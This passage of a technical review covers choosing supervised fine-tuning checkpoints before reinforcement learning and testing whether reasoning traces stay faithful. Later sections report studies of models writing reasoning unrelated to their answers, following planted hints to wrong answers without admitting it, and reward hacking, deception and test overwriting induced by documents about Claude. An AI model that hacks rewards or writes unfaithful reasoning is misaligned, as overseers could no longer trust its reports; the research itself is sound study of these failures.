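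The SFT score was least useful for Qwen3. Adding more SFT examples raised it substantially but left the final score unchanged, and repeating the examples lowered the final score. Some checkpoints finished below a copy of the model that had skipped SFT. But the checkpoints trained on the longest traces, or on an equal mixture of the longest and shortest, gave Qwen3's best final results. Qwen3 may have had little to gain from ordinary examples because it could already reason well enough for GRPO to work, like most of the models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

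A developer can still use the SFT score to reject very poor checkpoints, but it is too imprecise for choosing among good ones. In one set of experiments with Llama, it explained 43% of the variation in final scores (R² = 0.43, a correlation of about 0.66).

### Two passes or eight

In most of their experiments, Kang and colleagues also found that two passes through half of the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. This can be consistent with the harm from repetition because the comparisons hold different things fixed. Two passes through 50,000 examples take about as much compute as one pass through 100,000, so that comparison tests how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Going from two passes to eight on the same examples takes four times as much compute without adding any new examples.

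The likely explanation is that repetition has diminishing returns. A model learns only part of a long trace the first time, so a second pass can teach it more than a new example. By the eighth pass, it is mostly memorising the wording. Its rollouts also become more alike, which fits the fall in entropy that Aphale and Liu measured over repeated passes.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of early repetition more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematical traces in three ways, each with 640 updates. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

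| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |

The first two rows used the same amount of training, but the model that saw an eighth of the examples eight times did far better. Training on all 20,000 examples eight times worked better still, but took eight times as much computation.

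Ren and colleagues stopped after SFT, when eight passes over the data looked excellent. Mistral's eight-pass checkpoint also looked good after SFT, and the harm appeared only after reinforcement learning. Two passes are therefore a sensible default, and a developer who wants more needs a measure that can detect overtraining.

### Held-out loss and pass@64

Kang and colleagues propose two such measures. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on traces the model has not trained on. When they repeated the examples too often, SFT accuracy kept rising, but so did held-out loss, and the checkpoints with higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

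Accuracy and loss can both rise. Suppose, for example, that a held-out trace takes a step the model ranks second. An early checkpoint might give its top choice a probability of 60% and the second 30%, so the token adds 1.2 to the loss. An overtrained checkpoint might give them 98% and 1%, so the same token adds 4.6. Both checkpoints usually favor the same step and get similar scores. But the overtrained one will almost never sample the alternative in its rollouts, so GRPO can rarely compare the two.

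The other measure is pass@k with a large *k*, in this case 64. To estimate it for one problem, the researchers sampled *n* rollouts, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 rollouts, its pass@1 on that problem is only 1.6%, but its pass@64 is 69%. GRPO can learn from such a problem because, with the 16 rollouts per group that Kang and colleagues used, about 22% of groups would contain at least one success. Pass@64 therefore reflects problems that reinforcement learning can turn into reliable successes, which barely affect ordinary accuracy.

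To test the measures, the researchers fitted a straight line to half of their SFT checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the final scores, followed by R².

| What varied during SFT | Model | Accuracy (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
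| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 / 0.58 | – | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 / 0.73 | – | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Both measures ranked the checkpoints much better than accuracy did. Held-out loss has no entries in the last two rows because each dataset had its own held-out traces, and some traces are harder to predict than others whatever the model has learned.

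These results are strong, but each row covers only 10 to 17 SFT checkpoints, so the R² values are uncertain, especially for Mistral in the second row. The table also leaves out Qwen3, the model for which the SFT score was most misleading. The researchers treated the Qwen3 runs only as illustrations because their final scores were so similar, so nobody knows whether pass@64 would have ranked them correctly.

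Pass@64 also stops being useful when a model can guess the answer. The finite-field task has eleven possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@64 of 99.8%, and the measure could not have separated the three warm starts. For such tasks, a developer has to check each method's success rate on each type of problem. For multiple-choice questions, it also helps to remove the options and ask for a written answer.

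### Why studies disagree about the SFT score

Other studies have reached very different conclusions about how well SFT scores predict final scores. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies varied between checkpoints.

| Study | What differed between checkpoints | Did the SFT score predict the final score? |
|---|---|---|
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues, chess | Content of the examples, with the number of tokens fixed | Yes |
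| Kang and colleagues, mathematics | Number, repetition and length of the examples | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues, the PEAR study of logic puzzles | How SFT weights each token | Poorly, with several reversals |
| Misra and colleagues, school word problems | Correctness of the examples | Hardly at all |

In the chess study, the base model played too badly for reinforcement learning to work without SFT. Checkpoints with higher scores after SFT had usually learned more chess, and they kept that advantage through reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves in a checkpoint's reasoning and the quality of that reasoning also predicted how well it played afterward.

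Repetition and token weights can change how varied a model's rollouts are without changing how much it knows, so the SFT score and the final score can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k did not always preserve the ranking either, but their test was small and its results partly inconsistent, so this warning is tentative.

The near-zero correlation that Misra and colleagues report has a different cause. Reinforcement learning repaired nearly all the damage, which left few differences in the final scores to predict.

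The SFT score is therefore more reliable for comparing datasets that differ in how much a model learns from them than for deciding how long to train on one of them.

### How far to train

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, looked for the best moment to switch from SFT to reinforcement learning. They describe a checkpoint's potential by its ceiling, the score that reinforcement learning would approach with unlimited computation, and its plasticity, the distance from its SFT score to that ceiling. A checkpoint with a high SFT score but little plasticity can score lower after reinforcement learning than one with a lower SFT score and more plasticity.

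Nobody can train forever, so the researchers estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores during reinforcement learning:

$$P(x) = P_{\text{start}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{start}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

$P(x)$ is the score after computation *x*, $P_{\text{start}}$ is the SFT score and *A* is the ceiling. *C* is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how sharply the curve rises. Plasticity is $A - P_{\text{start}}$.

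Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 mathematical traces and started reinforcement learning from checkpoints throughout the run. They divided SFT into four phases according to the loss on 199 held-out traces.

| Phase | Held-out loss | Result of switching to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Not yet within 2% of its minimum | Lower ceiling |
| Stable | Within 2% of its minimum | Highest ceiling for large or difficult datasets |
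| Mild overfitting | 2% to 10% above its minimum | Often the highest ceiling for small or easy datasets |
| Severe overfitting | At least 10% above its minimum | Falling ceiling |

If the minimum loss is 0.40, for example, the stable phase extends up to 0.408 and severe overfitting starts at 0.44. With the full dataset, switching to RL in the adaptive phase gave a ceiling of 81.1, and continuing SFT into the stable phase, with 15 times as much computation, raised it to 85.7. A developer can identify the minimum only after passing it, so the SFT run has to continue slightly past it and save checkpoints along the way.

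The ceilings are extrapolations, and the gains a developer sees will usually be smaller. When the researchers repeated the work with Llama-3.2-3B, they reported scores the model had actually reached within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The best checkpoint's score rose from 67.1 to 70.1. The highest final score again came from a checkpoint in the stable phase. After very light SFT, reinforcement learning could make this model worse.

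Dataset size affected plasticity as well as the SFT score. With 1,000 carefully chosen traces, Qwen2.5-7B reached an SFT score of about 73.8 using one seventy-sixth of the computation the full dataset needed. But average plasticity was only 3.7 points with the small set, compared with 9.4 with the full one. Misra and colleagues got good results with far fewer examples, but on school word problems their base model could already partly solve. Among datasets of 102,000 traces, the hardest produced both the highest average SFT score and the highest average plasticity.

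Ding and colleagues also found that datasets with a lower minimum loss led to higher ceilings, with a correlation of −0.90 for Qwen and −0.98 for Llama. Kang and colleagues avoided comparing losses across datasets, but Ding and colleagues could do so because they used the same 199 held-out traces for every dataset and all their traces came from DeepSeek models. With traces from different sources, the loss could mostly reflect how closely the training traces resembled the output of whichever model wrote the held-out set.

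The correlations cover only five datasets, and for Llama the SFT score was just as good a guide, since the datasets ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning. This fits the chess result, because a model learns much more from 889,000 traces than from 1,000.

### The dip before the recovery

Stopping SFT too early can also be misleading. Ren and colleagues tracked several base models through eight passes over 20,000 mathematical traces. Scores on programming, science and instruction-following tests often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Mathematics scores sometimes dipped too, but only briefly. A developer who tested a checkpoint during the dip might conclude that the examples were bad when the model had only partly learned them.

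Response length helped show how far training had progressed. It rose sharply early on, when the models explored one unproductive path after another, and fell as their accuracy recovered. By the end, correct answers had shorter traces with less aimless exploration. A checkpoint from the period when responses were longest is probably a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, because many of its rollouts will hit the token limit before producing an answer.

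The recovery also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so the usual decline in the rate does not explain it. It depended on the model and the data. Weaker models gained little or nothing and tended to stay verbose, so if responses never get shorter, the traces may be too difficult for the model. In a stress test with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, scores fell again and responses grew longer. Long responses can therefore indicate either too little training or too much, and held-out loss can help distinguish the two.

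Ren and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning afterwards, so they did not test whether recovered checkpoints make better starting points. *Simple-OPD* (2026) offers indirect support, since 175 steps of SFT before on-policy distillation worked better than 40, particularly on tests outside the training domain.

Longer SFT also made models less safe, which accuracy tests would not detect. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, long traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes". A developer should test for this before reinforcement learning as well as after it.

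### Loops that the loss doesn't show

Held-out loss is easy to compute, but it covers only existing traces, so it can miss faults in the model's own rollouts.

The image-search project *HaPRL* had this problem. Its agents answer questions about large images by cropping one region after another. The developers started with 7,267 example conversations and kept the 6,757 with at most six turns, the limit for reinforcement learning. They then removed 700 more that consisted mostly of recovery phrases or repeated long sentences.

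Even after this filtering, the checkpoints with lower SFT loss often cropped the same region repeatedly. The developers therefore ran each checkpoint on 20 held-out prompts and chose one based on how often it gave an answer, specified a valid region, or ran too long, and on its average response length.

Twenty prompts are enough to detect a badly broken checkpoint, but not to compare two good ones. With one rollout per prompt, the test has a 12% chance of missing a looping problem that affects 10% of a model's rollouts. A measured answer rate of 80% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

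The final results also suggest that choosing among checkpoints of a poor SFT run has limited value. In a later experiment, the developers kept all 7,267 conversations, excluded turns after the sixth from the loss, and stopped after two passes instead of five. The table gives average accuracy on six image-search benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 40.07 before any of this training.

| SFT recipe | After SFT | After RL rewarding answers only | After RL with HaPRL's reward |
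|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, five passes | 31.36 | 33.98 | 44.26 |
| Unfiltered, two passes | 39.84 | 43.15 | 49.02 |

The unfiltered recipe was better at every stage, which suggests that five passes were too many and that a shorter run can matter more than a careful filter. The result doesn't show that looping traces are harmless, because the recipes also differed in the number of passes and in how they handled long conversations.

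### What the model can already put together

Pass@64 shows whether a checkpoint sometimes succeeds. If it never does, the developer also needs to know what the model lacks. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs each step when someone sets the step up for it. A model that can do every step but never produces a complete solution needs practice at combining the steps. If it fails at the steps too, SFT has to teach those first.

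Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The test problems combined two to four operations, and a model earned the reward only if every intermediate string was correct. Qu gave three small models different SFT examples, then the same 150 updates of GRPO. Each cell below shows pass@64 before GRPO, followed by accuracy after it.

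| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 / 17.2 | 2.0 / 23.4 | 9.3 / 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 / 0 | 0 / 47.6 | 0 / 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 / 45.2 | 63.3 / 97.9 | 7.3 / 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 / 98.8 | 98.7 / 98.9 | 53.3 / 86.8 |

The models in the third row performed both operations almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from GRPO because they never combined the two correctly. A hundred examples combining both operations were enough for all three to start learning. Among the nine checkpoints with any success before GRPO, pass@64 predicted the final ranking with one neighbouring pair reversed. Ordinary accuracy did almost as well, with two reversals.

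Gemma is an exception. After separate practice with F and G, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but GRPO raised its accuracy to 47.6%. In the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO, which gave GRPO enough successes to learn from. A developer should therefore measure pass@k on the problems that reinforcement learning will use, and should treat a score of zero as a sign that success is very rare, not impossible.

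Measuring the separate steps has not yet been shown to be a useful predictor. The models in the second row scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, although they used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that step-by-step tests are better predictors than pass@k, and real mathematics problems rarely divide into steps this cleanly. For now, such tests are more useful for deciding what to add to a dataset than for choosing a checkpoint.

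### An order for the checks

No single measure is reliable enough for choosing a checkpoint, but a developer can start with the measures that need little compute and run the others only on the checkpoints that pass. Before SFT starts, the developer should set aside about 200 traces whose problems are not in the training set, and plan to save a checkpoint at least once per epoch.

| Step | What to check | Warning sign |
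|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss on the held-out traces | Still falling at the last checkpoint, or 10% or more above its minimum |
| 2 | One rollout on each of 20 to 50 prompts, read by a person | Loops, invalid tool calls, missing answers or unusually long responses |
| 3 | 64 or more rollouts on each of about 200 problems from the reinforcement learning set | Accuracy rises between checkpoints while pass@64 falls, or most groups are entirely wrong |
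| 4 | Tests outside the training domain, including harmful requests | Scores below the base model's |
| 5 | A short reinforcement learning run from the best two or three checkpoints and from the base model | Flat reward, collapsing entropy, more rollouts at the token limit, or no advantage over the base model |

If the loss is still falling in step 1, the developer should continue SFT before testing anything else. Checkpoints whose loss is far above the minimum can usually be discarded, though with a small or easy dataset it is worth keeping one from the mild overfitting phase. The developer should use the loss to choose only between checkpoints from the same dataset, unless all the candidate datasets come from similar sources and share one held-out set.

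Step 3 takes the most compute of the steps before reinforcement learning. Sampling 64 rollouts for each of 200 problems takes 12,800 rollouts per checkpoint. Sampling 256 per problem gives a steadier estimate but takes 51,200, the same number as 25 GRPO steps with 128 problems and 16 rollouts each. Someone should read a few of the successes on problems the model rarely solves, because lucky guesses inflate pass@64. For problems the model never solves, the halfway test suggested earlier for comparing sources is also useful. If the model often succeeds from the midpoint, that suggests the dataset needs more complete solutions to similar problems.

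A low score in step 4 may only mean the model is still in the dip. If responses are also long and the held-out loss is still falling, more SFT is a better option than a new dataset. If the loss has passed its minimum, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or use fewer passes.

The pilot run in step 5 can expose problems that no SFT measurement will, such as a reward that never rises. But the model with the fastest early gains may not finish best, so Kang and colleagues consider it generally ineffective to stop reinforcement learning early and pick the model that is ahead. In the finite-field runs, for example, a 40-step pilot would have measured mostly how quickly the mixed model sorted its methods, not how much it could later improve them.

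The developer should therefore use the pilot to eliminate checkpoints that fail, and complete the runs for the rest. When there are many candidates, a few complete runs can also help the developer judge the others. When Kang and colleagues compared different choices of examples, they used three finished runs to fit a line predicting final score from pass@64. The line explained about 90% of the variation in the final scores of the remaining checkpoints.

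## Checking whether the written reasoning still explains the answer

Pass@64 and held-out loss help predict a model's accuracy after reinforcement learning, but they are little help in judging whether its traces can be trusted. Two warm starts can lead to similar accuracy but very different traces. That difference matters if people use the traces to check answers or to find out why a model misbehaved.

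A trace is faithful if it is consistent with the final answer and includes what influenced that answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong: if a model miscalculates 6 × 2 as 10 and uses the 10 to reach its answer, the trace still explains the answer. A flawless derivation is unfaithful if the model copied the answer from a hint in the prompt and the trace doesn't mention the hint.

### Strong moves with unrelated reasons

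The clearest comparison comes from the chess study by Dionisopoulos and colleagues (ICML 2026). They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which made a legal move only 8% of the time. Two of their datasets contain answers from a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. In move notation, e1e2 means moving the piece on e1 to e2.

| Dataset | What the model learns to write | Example |
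|---|---|---|
| Best Move | The best move in the position | f4g2 |
| Best Line | The next four to six moves if both sides play well, then the change in the engine's evaluation | e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21] |

The −21 means the evaluation falls by 21 hundredths of a pawn. Neither dataset contains reasoning in words. In trial runs with 15 million tokens of SFT, both worked better when the researchers mixed in some of their other data, including written solutions from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The main runs used 60 million tokens of each mixture. A third model trained on the Best Move mixture and then on the Best Line mixture, for 120 million tokens in all.

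Each checkpoint then went through the same reinforcement learning, which used a variant of GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. In the 16,384 problems, the model had to play a good move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list a piece's legal moves. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Best Move | Best Line | Best Move, then Best Line |
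|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves when playing freely | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of those moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the two five-option tasks | 60% and 58% | 57% and 62% | 62% and 64% |
| Share of moves mentioned in traces that are legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Reasoning quality (1 to 10) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

All three models play well for their size, with the Best Move model somewhat ahead of the Best Line model when playing freely. They differ more in the last row of the table, which averages GPT-OSS-120B's scores for how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was in 400 traces from each model. The Best Move model's average of 2.2 means its faithfulness score was below 5, because neither of the other scores can be less than 1. The separate faithfulness scores confirm that reinforcement learning made this model unfaithful, while the models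 trained on whole lines largely stayed faithful.

One trace from the Best Move model starts with a possible king move to f2, then turns to activating the rooks. The final answer is b2b3, a move that appears nowhere in the reasoning. The judge gave the trace 1 out of 10 for faithfulness.

To check the judge, two of the researchers scored some traces themselves without knowing which model had written them. Their faithfulness scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43, higher than for effectiveness or efficiency. The judge's faithfulness scores are therefore too unreliable for assessing a single trace, but good enough to detect a large difference averaged over 400 traces.

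The Best Move model's traces also became more factual as they became less faithful. The share of moves it mentioned that were legal rose from 48% before reinforcement learning to 83% afterwards, although the reward never checked the trace. A developer who measured only factual errors would have missed the decline in faithfulness.

### Why whole lines might help

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that Best Line teaches the model how the game works. To predict a line, the model has to track how each move changes the board and then judge the final position, and it can use both skills when it reasons in words. Best Move teaches only a direct link from position to move. After Best Move training, reinforcement learning may strengthen a tendency to choose the move first and then write a justification for it. This could also explain why reinforcement learning was steadier from the Best Line checkpoint,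 though one run from each checkpoint is weak evidence about stability.

The idea is plausible, but the study's other results only partly support it. On unusual checkmate puzzles that were not included in reinforcement learning, the Best Line model scored 8.5% and the Best Move model 5.3%. On factual questions about the board, Best Line led by 60.9% to 39.5% after SFT, but Best Move led by 71.1% to 64.7% after reinforcement learning.

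In the smaller trial runs with 15 million tokens of SFT, reasoning quality also fell, from 4.2 to 2.4 for Best Line alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 for its mixture. Some of that drop may reflect lower effectiveness or efficiency rather than lower faithfulness. The main Best Line model played trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, about twice as often as the Best Move model (25% against 12%), and such moves may be easier to justify.

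Training the model on explanations didn't reliably solve the problem. In another dataset, strong models that could see the engine's line explained in English how a proposed move would play out. After SFT on this dataset and reinforcement learning, reasoning quality fell from 4.3 to 2.4. Some of the explanations were false, including one that described a loss of material that had not happened.

### What the SFT checkpoint could predict

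Task scores, legal-move rates and reasoning quality predicted how well the chess models would play, but not which of the two main models would become unfaithful. Before reinforcement learning, the Best Move checkpoint scored 5.0 for reasoning quality and the Best Line checkpoint scored 4.9, and 48% of the moves in both models' traces were legal.

Counting reasoning strategies was no more useful. The researchers counted the four habits Gandhi and colleagues studied, along with self-correction and tree search. Weaker models, which tended to earn reward with trivial moves, nearly always used fewer strategies after reinforcement learning. Stronger models used some strategies more often and others less often.

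The predictability of the text helps explain why written-out tree search did harm. The researchers trained a small model on each dataset and measured the share of held-out tokens it could then predict with over 99.5% confidence. The share was 71% for the tree-search examples, 29% for Best Move and 24% for Best Line. Most of the tree-search text consisted of stock phrases that the model quickly memorised, so it learned chess from few of the tokens. Although the text looked like careful reasoning, it was worse preparation than a dataset of bare moves.

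### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A judge can tell whether a trace agrees with an answer, but not whether it produced the answer. A model could settle on a move at once and then write a convincing argument for it. To test for this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, interrupt the model. They cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the result with what happens after the full trace:

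$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the answer has a probability of 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% from then on, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms). If the probability starts at 88% and ends at 90%, CIR is almost zero, because the answer was already almost as likely before the model wrote any of the trace.

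A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the trace contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the other model gives the same answer both times, the trace counts as sufficient. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle using reinforcement learning without a warm start. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without a trace improved about as much as the one trained to write one. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points.

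A small amount of SFT on high-quality traces before reinforcement learning raised both causal importance and sufficiency, and reinforcement learning then raised them further. Without SFT, puzzles with higher values at the start of reinforcement learning also tended to have higher values at the end, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. If the model never needed its trace to answer, rewarding the answer does little to make it start using one.

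That fits the chess result, because Best Move examples train a model to answer without a reasoning trace. But Dionisopoulos and colleagues relied on a judge and did not interrupt their models, so we don't know how much either model's moves depended on what it wrote.

Unfaithful traces can also lower accuracy when the rewards are poor. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on only eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward kept rising for about 300 steps, by which point its MATH-500 score had risen 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward levelled off after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points on MATH-500. Llama's rollouts were more varied, but their steps often didn't support the answer, a sign that the model had memorised the answers.

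The researchers then warm-started the base Llama model on the same problems in two ways, with SFT on full reasoning traces or on final solutions alone. Only the full traces made its reasoning more faithful and let it generalise from few problems, noisy rewards, and rewards that use no reference answers. The chess models had thousands of problems and exact rewards from an engine, which may be why the Best Move model could play so well even though its traces explained so little.

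### Teaching a model to admit that it used a hint

To be faithful, a trace must be consistent with its answer and include the real reason for it. Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out that reason by planting a hint in the prompt, because they then know what the trace should include.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used seven kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A, and another was metadata that seemed to leak the answer.

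Their warm start, verbalization fine-tuning, uses only two of the seven hints. The researchers ask the model each question with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention this influence, another model takes the reasoning produced without the hint and edits it to include an acknowledgment. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the model trains on its ordinary reasoning. In one example, the question concerns a state law against buying from companies that trade with Cuba, and the hint is an earlier answer of B that the researchers had forced the model to give. The original trace reaches the correct answer, C. The edited trace includes an acknowledgment that the earlier answer is influencing the model towards B, and then ends with B.

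So the dataset deliberately includes wrong answers, with accurate accounts of how the model reached them. Filtering out every incorrect trace would remove the most important examples.

The researchers then ran GRPO with a deliberately flawed reward. 90% of the questions included a hint, and on those the model earned reward only for following it to the wrong answer. They compared three starting points: the original model, the model after verbalization fine-tuning, and the model after debiasing, which had trained it to answer as if the hint weren't there. The table covers the five hints that neither treatment had used. A response counts as undetected if it follows the hint without admitting it.

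| Treatment before RL | Undetected before RL | Admits using the hint, after RL | Undetected after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Debiasing | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 6% | 94% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the hints at least 99% of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning therefore made the exploitation visible but did not reduce it. Accuracy on questions without hints also fell for all three models, from 70–73% to 60–65%.

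Debiasing looked like the better treatment before reinforcement learning because it stopped the model from following hints. But training on the flawed reward made the model follow them again, and it had become even less likely to mention them. The other treatment trained the model to admit hints, and that habit survived because admitting a hint doesn't conflict with following it.

After verbalization fine-tuning, the model admitted a hint's influence in about 43% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and falsely claimed it in about 3% of the others. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate of admission to 94%, although it never rewarded admissions. A rule from Abdulsalam and colleagues suggests why. It takes the share of successes that have a feature and subtracts the share of failures that have it. The flawed reward counts following a hint as a success, so the difference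 for admissions is roughly 0.43 − 0.03 = 0.40. Because this is positive, GRPO makes admissions more common. This is only an estimate, because it treats every success as a case of following the hint, but it shows how a habit from the warm start can spread without being rewarded itself.

The admissions became less useful over time. Early ones often included the answer the model would have given without the hint, while later ones mostly just mentioned the hint. By the end, almost every response included an admission, even when the hint had made no difference. This is accurate if the model follows every hint, but it would cause many false alarms in ordinary use.

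In a second experiment, the researchers left three of the hints out of reinforcement learning. The treated model still learned to follow them, and did so undetected in 15% of its responses, against 63% with no treatment and 66% with debiasing. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one model and fairly similar hints, and the judge was told which hint to look for. Real exploits can be much harder to recognise. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on tasks where a model must reason to find an exploit, training it to write about exploits could help it find more.

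Without such training, models are poor at reporting what they do. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) finds that when models often exploit flawed rewards after reinforcement learning, they mention it inconsistently and mostly in passing.

### Documents that describe a behaviour

Text can affect how a model pursues reward even if it contains no traces. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One set of documents said that Claude always exploits flaws in its reward and the other said that it never does, but neither set demonstrated an exploit.

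On tasks that encouraged shortcuts, a small Claude model exploited the reward in 4.1% of responses before training on the documents, 7.2% after the first set and 2.9% after the second. The first set also increased the share of responses with written reasoning about maximising reward from 0.1% to 4.5%.

Realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and overwriting the tests that grade a program. Smaller effects, including slightly more reward exploitation and sometimes more flattery of users' political views, often remained but were much weaker. Hu and colleagues tested SFT and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that using both would remove more.

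A further test suggests that some of the influence can stay hidden until later training. After SFT for helpfulness, none of the models reasoned about reward often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that accepted exploits as well as proper solutions. All the models exploited the reward more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

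A trace shows a model what to write for a given problem, so someone can inspect it for bad habits. These documents described how a model like Claude behaves, and the model then behaved that way on tasks the documents never mentioned. A filter for bad traces would have missed all of them. The risk for a warm start is probably small, since the researchers used 92 to 150 million tokens on one theme and describe the work as preliminary. The result is still a reason to check the general text in an SFT mixture as well as the traces.

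### The language of the reasoning

People can check a reasoning trace only if they can read it. DeepSeek used a warm start partly to make R1's traces readable, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tests the same idea in Greek with four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Given 1,000 questions in Greek, the original models never reasoned fully in Greek. They wrote mostly in English or a mixture of languages, even when told to use Greek.

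Accuracy scores can miss changes in the language and length of a model's reasoning. After SFT on a corpus that included about 59,000 Greek traces, the models reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions, but accuracy didn't improve. It ranged from 68.7% to 76.4% across three runs that differed only in their seed, though all three reasoned in Greek. In a separate comparison, the original Alibaba model and a fine-tuned version both scored 72.9%, but a typical trace was 1,010 words for the original and 150 for the fine-tuned version.

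After SFT on traces written only in Greek, the Alibaba model could no longer follow an instruction to reason in English, failing on all 1,000 questions. A version trained on each problem and its trace in both languages reasoned in the language of the question and followed the instruction 44.8% of the time. With the same training data, OpenAI's model followed it 62.5% of the time, and NVIDIA's two models never did.

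The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the Alibaba model, with several different rewards:

| Reward | Reasons in Greek | No answer in the requested format | Answer leaks into the trace | Obeys "reason in English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 98.0% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% |
| Correct answer, format and finishing on time | 98.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
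| The same, plus language and obeying the instruction | 98.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% |

SFT established the language, and reinforcement learning fixed the format without changing the language. The random reward rules out the possibility that any further training would have had the same effect.

DeepSeek had to add a reward for keeping to one language, so it is surprising that the model kept reasoning in Greek without one. The run may have been too short to change that. It used 2,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, trained only a small set of added parameters, and had one seed per reward. The study shows that a Greek speaker could follow the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answer.

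### What to measure before and after

A developer should run the same tests on the SFT checkpoint, at several points during reinforcement learning, and on the final model. The chess checkpoints looked alike before reinforcement learning, so testing only the SFT checkpoint isn't enough. Testing only the final model can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused a problem.

| Question | Test | Warning sign |
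|---|---|---|
| Does the answer follow from the trace? | Remove the answer and have another model infer it from the trace | The two answers agree less often as accuracy rises |
| Does the answer depend on the trace? | Cut traces off at several points and make the model answer | The final answer is already likely at the start |
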